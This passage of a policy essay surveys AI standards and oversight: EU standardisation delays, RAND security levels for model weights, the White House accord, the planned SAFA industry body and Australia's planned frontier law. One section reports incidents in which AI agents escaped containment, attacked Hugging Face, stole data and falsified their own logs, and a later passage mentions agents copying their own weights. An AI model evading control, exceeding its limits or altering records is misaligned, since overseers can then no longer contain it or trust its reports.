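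The easiest criticism of JTC 21 to substantiate is that it is slow, and the committee's defenders mainly dispute the cause. Smith describes it as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, and notes that the Commission wants standards in areas where no established practice exists to write down. He adds that harmonised standards have been late before. These points are a fair defence of the committee, but a weaker defence of lawmakers who made companies' compliance depend on work that nobody had done.

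CEN and CENELEC responded in October 2025 by deciding that a draft with a positive enquiry result can go straight to publication without the formal vote. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary, and says the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. If a patients' charity found a serious gap during the enquiry, the standard could therefore still be published with that gap, and companies might rely on that version for years.

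The second complaint is that large companies dominate the work. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in January 2025 that about 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. In reply, the Commission cited a survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The two results may differ mainly in how they classify consultants, who can be formally independent while working for a technology company.

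Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because the membership list does not show who employs each expert and, under the committee's code of conduct, participants must not reveal one another's affiliations without consent. The Commission argues that companies should play a central part because they have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards. It also pays for other groups to take part. On average, the consumer body ANEC gets €1.37 million a year for its work on all kinds of standards, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) gets €366,000. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness and publishes the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

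These groups have had some influence. A small-business group chairs the working group that produced EN 18286, and ANEC contributed to the text from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But a company can send five engineers to every meeting, while a consumer group shares a few experts among many committees. Even an accurate count of members is therefore a poor measure of this imbalance.

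Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint about secrecy to the European Ombudsman. It pointed out that the EU's highest court treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and argued that the public should be able to see the minutes and know who wrote the standards. The Commission accepted that it must disclose standards it has cited, but said that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On 25 November 2026, the Ombudsman found no maladministration, but she stressed the importance of transparency and suggested how the Commission could press standards bodies to be more open, according to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026).

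The Commission's distinction makes sense legally but helps the public very little. The committee has already made its choices by the time the Commission cites a standard, so anyone who wants to know why the committee rejected a stricter requirement needs to read its minutes.

The most fundamental objection is that some of these choices are value judgements rather than technical decisions. If a triage tool misses 2% of heart attacks in men and 4% in women, engineers can measure the gap, but whether it is acceptable is a question of fairness. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that much of the real rule-making would happen in standards bodies, which have little experience of fundamental rights.

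The Commission points out that it reviews each of the committee's standards before citing it, and that the European Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. These controls guard against a standard that contradicts the Act, but they are weaker where the Act is vague. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so a Commission official has no figure to compare with the committee's. A standard can avoid this problem by telling companies to set and justify their own limits, but then each company makes the judgement about fairness, with even less public debate.

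### How consumer devices went from a code to a law

In the UK, security guidance for internet-connected cameras, toys and speakers has already gone from voluntary advice to law. The government published a code of practice with 13 guidelines in October 2018. ETSI turned it into a specification in 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. The UK then used it as the basis for a law that took effect on 29 April 2024.

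The law made only three parts of the standard compulsory. Manufacturers must not ship devices with shared or easily guessed default passwords. They must publish a way to report security flaws, and they must tell buyers how long they will supply security updates, though the law sets no minimum period. Manufacturers issue their own statement of compliance for each product, but the regulator can impose fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue.

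Australia followed with a law passed in 2024. Its mandatory rules for smart devices took effect on 4 March 2026 and draw on the same standard, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026). A manufacturer that sells in both countries can therefore design products to one set of requirements, which is much of the reason for taking a national code to an international body.

The available compliance figures suggest that the voluntary stage achieved little by itself. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, has regularly counted how many makers of connected consumer products publish a way to report security flaws. About a tenth did so in 2018, and only about a quarter in 2022. This is one of the cheapest requirements in the standard to meet, since a web page and a monitored email address are enough. The count covers manufacturers worldwide, including some that do not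 sell in the UK, and does not measure how often attackers break into their devices.

The UK's AI code has so far moved faster than its code for devices, becoming a European standard in less than a year. If lawmakers treated it as they did the device code, they would probably start with duties an inspector can check in minutes, such as publishing a policy on reporting vulnerabilities. The duty to withstand adversarial attacks would have to wait for an agreed pass mark.

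## Standards for developers of the most capable models

The company that built the hospital's chatbot rents its language model from another company, which may be a frontier developer, one of the few that train the most capable models. EN 304 223 applies to frontier developers just as it does to the maker of a triage tool. They have to protect their models, but the standard does not specify how strong an attacker they must keep out. Defences that suit a small software company may be useless against a foreign intelligence service.

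### Stealing a model

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer can't recall the copy or send it a security update. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group founded by several leading developers. Its *Issue Brief* calls conventional measures such as security policies and guarded buildings essential, but argues that frontier models also need protections of their own.

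A developer whose model was stolen would bear only part of the harm. If criminals used the model to attack hospitals, the developer would lose some of its lead over competitors, while hospitals and patients would suffer the rest of the harm. The developer's own tolerance for risk is therefore a poor guide to how much it should spend on security.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, proposes five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker that a developer at that level can probably stop.

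| Level | Attacker | Resources assumed for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A few days and up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for an opportunity | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking units | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
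| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five levels of security against theft of a model's weights. A developer can test a claim to level 3 by hiring ten security professionals for a few months and seeing whether they get the weights. The report lists 38 ways to steal them, from exploiting software flaws to bribing staff, so a developer that blocks only the obvious ones has not reached the higher levels. According to the report, developers will probably need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

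Developers can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. If a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, a thief could copy them all in about 2.2 hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, the copy would take more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. The servers could still send about 200,000 words of answers per second. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

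Developers have been quicker to name the attackers they defend against than to agree on how strong their security should be. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Google DeepMind's policy of February 2025 used RAND's security scale and recommended level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic wrote its own security standard, meant to stop most criminals but not the most capable states, and first applied it to a model in May 2025. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models tells developers to name the attackers they are defending against, including outside criminals and insiders. California requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but lets them decide how strong that security should be.

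The attackers' budgets in RAND's table date from 2024 and may already be too high. The AI Security Institute has found that the length of hacking tasks models can complete on their own doubles every few months. If a lone hacker with $10,000 can now do what used to take a team with $1 million, level 2 defences no longer stop the attackers they were built for. A standard based on these levels would have to make developers repeat the tests with current tools.

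### When the model is the attacker

RAND's levels are designed around theft by people. In addition to theft, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists misuse by staff and harmful actions by the AI itself as dangers that can arise before release.

*Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (Trager, 2026), the Greek version of an article in *Foreign Affairs*, describes a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environments. The agents found one another, took over part of the company's infrastructure, and set up a message board to plan an attack on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of AI models. They then broke in and stole private information. No person had told them to do this, and they found a way to falsify the records of what they had done.

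Public testers had trouble too. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. The institute had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that it paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By October, it could resume most of its work. The institute had no product to sell, so commercial pressure cannot fully explain these incidents.

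EN 304 223 fits this problem badly. It requires testing before deployment, but here the testing caused the harm. It also requires logs, which are much less useful if the system under test can alter them.

NIST and its partners define a "control incident" in their October guidance on incidents as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that the computer system is the target in an ordinary security incident, whereas the AI is the source of a control incident. An agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instruction does not meet the definition, because somebody did instruct it. The hospital's chatbot could therefore give a dangerous answer without causing a control incident. The guidance also warns developers to watch for agents copying their own model weights.

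OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages for a model: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape containment to find weaknesses in it. Other developers could adopt these practices as a common baseline. For now, though, OpenAI both sets the conditions and judges whether it has met them.

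Any such baseline would need frequent revision. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful ways to monitor AI systems could stop working well as the technology develops. An ISO or IEC committee has up to three years to bring a project to its final stage. A standard that named one monitoring method could be out of date before publication, so it would be safer to specify what developers must be able to detect and how often they must prove that they can.

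### British advice without legal powers

The UK is starting with advice to developers, publishing the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) on 12 October 2026. The paper sets out the practices the institute thinks developers most urgently need. The institute says it does not want to impose requirements. It wants to work on the practices with industry, other governments and technical bodies, and thinks the results could later inform formal standards.

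EN 304 223 followed the same route and took just over two years to go from international advice to a European standard. At that pace, a standard for frontier developers would arrive in late 2028. It could take longer, because much of EN 304 223 restated familiar security practice, whereas methods for containing AI agents are new and experts still disagree about how well they work.

The institute relies on developers' goodwill for access to models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, so it cannot check developers that do not cooperate. Goodwill may not be enough if another government objects. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until it had finished a review, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.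 The institute wrote that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Members of Parliament on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee want firmer rules. Their report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a developer will disclose an incident, or act when the institute considers a model more dangerous than the developer does. The committee identified ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to see models, enforce containment during training, or stop a release. It also called for a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

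The government has promised to legislate "wherever necessary". In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said the government's October plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. On 4 December, King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles, which state that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles have industry backing but are not designed to shape regulation.

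### The White House accord

The American approach is faster but leaves more to the companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

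The accord has the advantage of covering training, since the incidents of 2026 showed that models can do damage at that stage. Its main weakness is that the company writes the controls and hires the auditor. Auditors in Gujarat often under-reported pollution under this arrangement. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, presents the free choice of auditor as a strength because it avoids government licensing. But the six companies could also avoid licensing if they copied the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors were randomly assigned and paid from a shared fund.

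On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for putting its controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and aims to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

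The companies will therefore hire their auditors up to a month before they have to settle what the auditors will check. An auditor could use that month to learn how the company works, but the company could also use it to write minimum standards it already knows it can pass. It is still unclear whether the six companies will share one set of standards or each write their own, which matters to buyers who want to compare the companies.

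A company that breaks its promise faces no agreed penalty. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding". The Cato Institute suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive the public, could punish a signatory for failing to keep a public commitment. This would be easiest if the company had made a specific claim, such as that an outside auditor had examined every model before release. Proving that a company's controls were not "robust" would be much harder, because nobody has defined the word.

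The accord says it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law later. A government task force is preparing a report on AI's risks and opportunities. It has 120 days from 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report should come out around 1 February, just after the deadline for the minimum standards.

### The developers' own standards authority

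Three of the signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are planning a permanent standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with its competitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that they tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026) adds in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out its enforcement powers. As of early December, the companies do not appear to have launched it.

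SAFA would write rules for reporting incidents, define what developers' voluntary commitments mean in practice, and decide who is qualified to audit them. It would also support outside organisations that test models before release. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, the planners disagree about whether SAFA should run its own tests, because some doubt that the US government's testing centre has the resources to do the job.

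Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not settled SAFA's membership either. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's report on a Chinese financial news site, says that Meta and many developers of open models will probably be outside the first round of evaluations. SAFA would later decide which models are capable enough to need one. The three companies originally wanted federal oversight, but the White House's draft order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Both men later signed the accord, perhaps because it creates no regulator.

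### How FINRA works

The developers based their approach on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms and gets its funding from them. FINRA is a private organisation, but much of its power comes from the law.

In 1938, Congress passed the law that allows such bodies. A firm that trades securities for the public must generally belong to FINRA. FINRA submits proposed rules to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's securities regulator, which normally publishes them for comment and decides whether to approve them. FINRA's staff inspect firms and bring cases against those that break the rules. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

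The penalties include fines, suspension and expulsion. Expulsion is a serious threat because a firm that has to belong to FINRA cannot operate without being a member. But FINRA cannot always expel a firm on its own authority. In November 2024, a federal appeals court blocked it from expelling Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The court thought a private body probably could not make such a decision without government review.

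SAFA would resemble FINRA in using the industry's money and technical knowledge. Developers know better than most officials how their models fail, and shared rules for reporting incidents would let them learn from one another. But no law would require a developer to join, and no regulator would approve the rules. A company that SAFA expelled might lose customers who valued membership, but it could still legally release new models.

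FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without much effect on its budget. If SAFA's three founders shared its costs equally, expelling one would cut its income by a third. The other two would also be expelling a direct competitor, which could look self-interested even if the decision was right.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American standards body that would test models for up to 30 days before release. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to sell in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, calls a FINRA-style body under the SEC a reasonable idea, but notes that AI developers differ from brokers in important ways.

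Testing a frontier model requires more secrecy than inspecting a broker, because the test might reveal a new method of attack that a foreign army would want. A body with early access to every leading model would also be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, and would need security at the top of RAND's scale. A FINRA inspector can check whether a broker holds enough capital, but experts have not agreed on how to measure whether a model is safe, and the model may change after the test.

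The paper also raises concerns about who funds evaluators. It compares developers that fund their own evaluators to the companies that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the industry's influence by having more public members than industry members on its board, though public members can acquire conflicts of interest too. The paper proposes going further by letting companies pay for shared testing tools but using only money from outside the industry to define what "safe" means.

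### Australia's planned law

Of the four routes, only Australia's has planned legal duties. On 10 November 2026, its government announced that it would legislate rules for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. The rules will be part of what it calls the Australian AI Standards, which would be binding law despite the name.

Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish their safety and security frameworks, and adapt as the rules change. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise.

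The announcement came with the recommendations of a government review into how OpenAI agents had got into an Australian government health website. The government called OpenAI's disclosure of the incident inadequate. The review suggested considering compulsory reporting within a fixed time, including for misaligned behaviour that does not involve a conventional data breach.

The government has not yet published a bill or start date, or decided which companies count as "frontier", what makes an incident reportable, what "rapidly" means, or how large the penalties will be. It has accepted a recommendation to explore limits on using companies' own reports against them. Such limits would encourage companies to report problems early, but if they were too generous, a careless company could avoid punishment by reporting its own failures.

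Enforcement abroad will be difficult. Australian inspectors cannot enter a laboratory in San Francisco on their own authority, so the regulator's main leverage will be control over access to Australian customers. A large developer may decide that the Australian market is worth the effort of complying, but if it leaves instead, Australian hospitals could lose models they depend on. The law could also do little about a foreign developer that publishes its model weights for anyone to download.

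| | UK best practice | White House accord | SAFA | Australian plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | AI Security Institute, with developers and others | The signatories, within four agreed layers | A body set up by three developers | The government and Parliament |
| Who checks | The institute, where developers give it access | Internal team, hired auditor and board committee | Qualified outside auditors and testers, perhaps SAFA too | New regulator and independent evaluators |
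| What happens on a breach | No penalty, because there is no duty | No agreed penalty; possible FTC action | Not announced | "Significant penalties" |
| What is undecided | Which practices become formal standards, and when | What counts as adequate; whether the six share standards | Membership, powers and its own role in testing | Scope, deadlines, penalties and start date |

American developers will face some binding rules at home in any case. Tam notes in *United States* that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor hired under the accord could therefore also help a company meet the Illinois requirement, if Illinois would accept that auditor.

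A developer that sells worldwide would prefer not to face a different test in every country. In November, Canada, five other countries and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the "Paris call", promising to work towards common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that nobody had explained how to enforce the promises. On 3 December, Trager proposed that governments create an international standards body for AI, modelled on those in global finance. He considers this realistic in the near term, unlike a binding treaty between the United States and China.

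### The case for and against self-regulation

Speed is the best argument for letting developers regulate themselves. The companies that signed the accord in September are due to have auditors by the end of December, whereas the EU took about three years and five months to get from its first request to its first cited AI standard. Developers can change their own rules within days of an incident. They already have the models, logs and specialists that a new regulator would spend years trying to obtain.

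Companies' record on voluntary promises is less encouraging. Among their earlier commitments to the White House, they did particularly badly on protecting model weights. The public has the most reason to want a high standard in this area, since people outside the companies would suffer much of the harm from a theft.

Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose thorough testing delays each release by two months. A developer that skips it gains two months of sales, and its competitors then have a reason to skip it as well. A promise among all the leading developers could remove that advantage, but only if each can see that the others are keeping it. One new competitor that never signed could give the others a reason to skip testing again. A legal requirement covers newcomers too, at least within the country that passes it.

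Hassabis has proposed starting with voluntary tests and making them compulsory later, which would let developers find out which tests work before the law requires them. The UK's rules for connected devices followed this path, but took more than five years to go from voluntary code to law. A government taking this approach to frontier models could set the date for compulsory rules in advance, so that developers cannot extend the voluntary stage by being slow to agree.

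### Competition law

American antitrust law generally allows competitors to write standards together, because common standards can help customers. But it forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, and companies have used safety standards to keep out rivals.

In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to stop a widely used American fire safety code from approving plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association that published the code and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to approve plastic failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that acting through a private standards body did not make the company behind the plan immune from antitrust law.

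SAFA could run into a similar dispute even if no one packs a meeting with supporters. Suppose it required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model after release. The rule would make sense for safety, but no developer of open-weight models could meet it, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep using them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from a rule that excluded cheaper competitors. According to 李's report, some people in the industry already fear that SAFA will become a barrier for open-model developers.

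An agreement to slow down would carry more legal risk than an agreement on how to test, since customers would wait longer for better products. Good intentions might not be enough of a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because antitrust law does not let an industry decide for itself that competition is harmful.

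SAFA could reduce the risk by opening its committees to smaller developers and outside experts, publishing its reasons, and keeping prices and release dates out of its discussions. If a standards body follows open and balanced procedures, a 2004 law also limits the damages it may have to pay, but the law does not protect the companies that take part.

FINRA is better protected from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises it. Courts have held that securities law can override antitrust law where the two conflict and the SEC actively regulates the conduct. An authority without government oversight could not rely on that protection, so SAFA may also have become harder to defend in court when the plan for federal oversight stalled.
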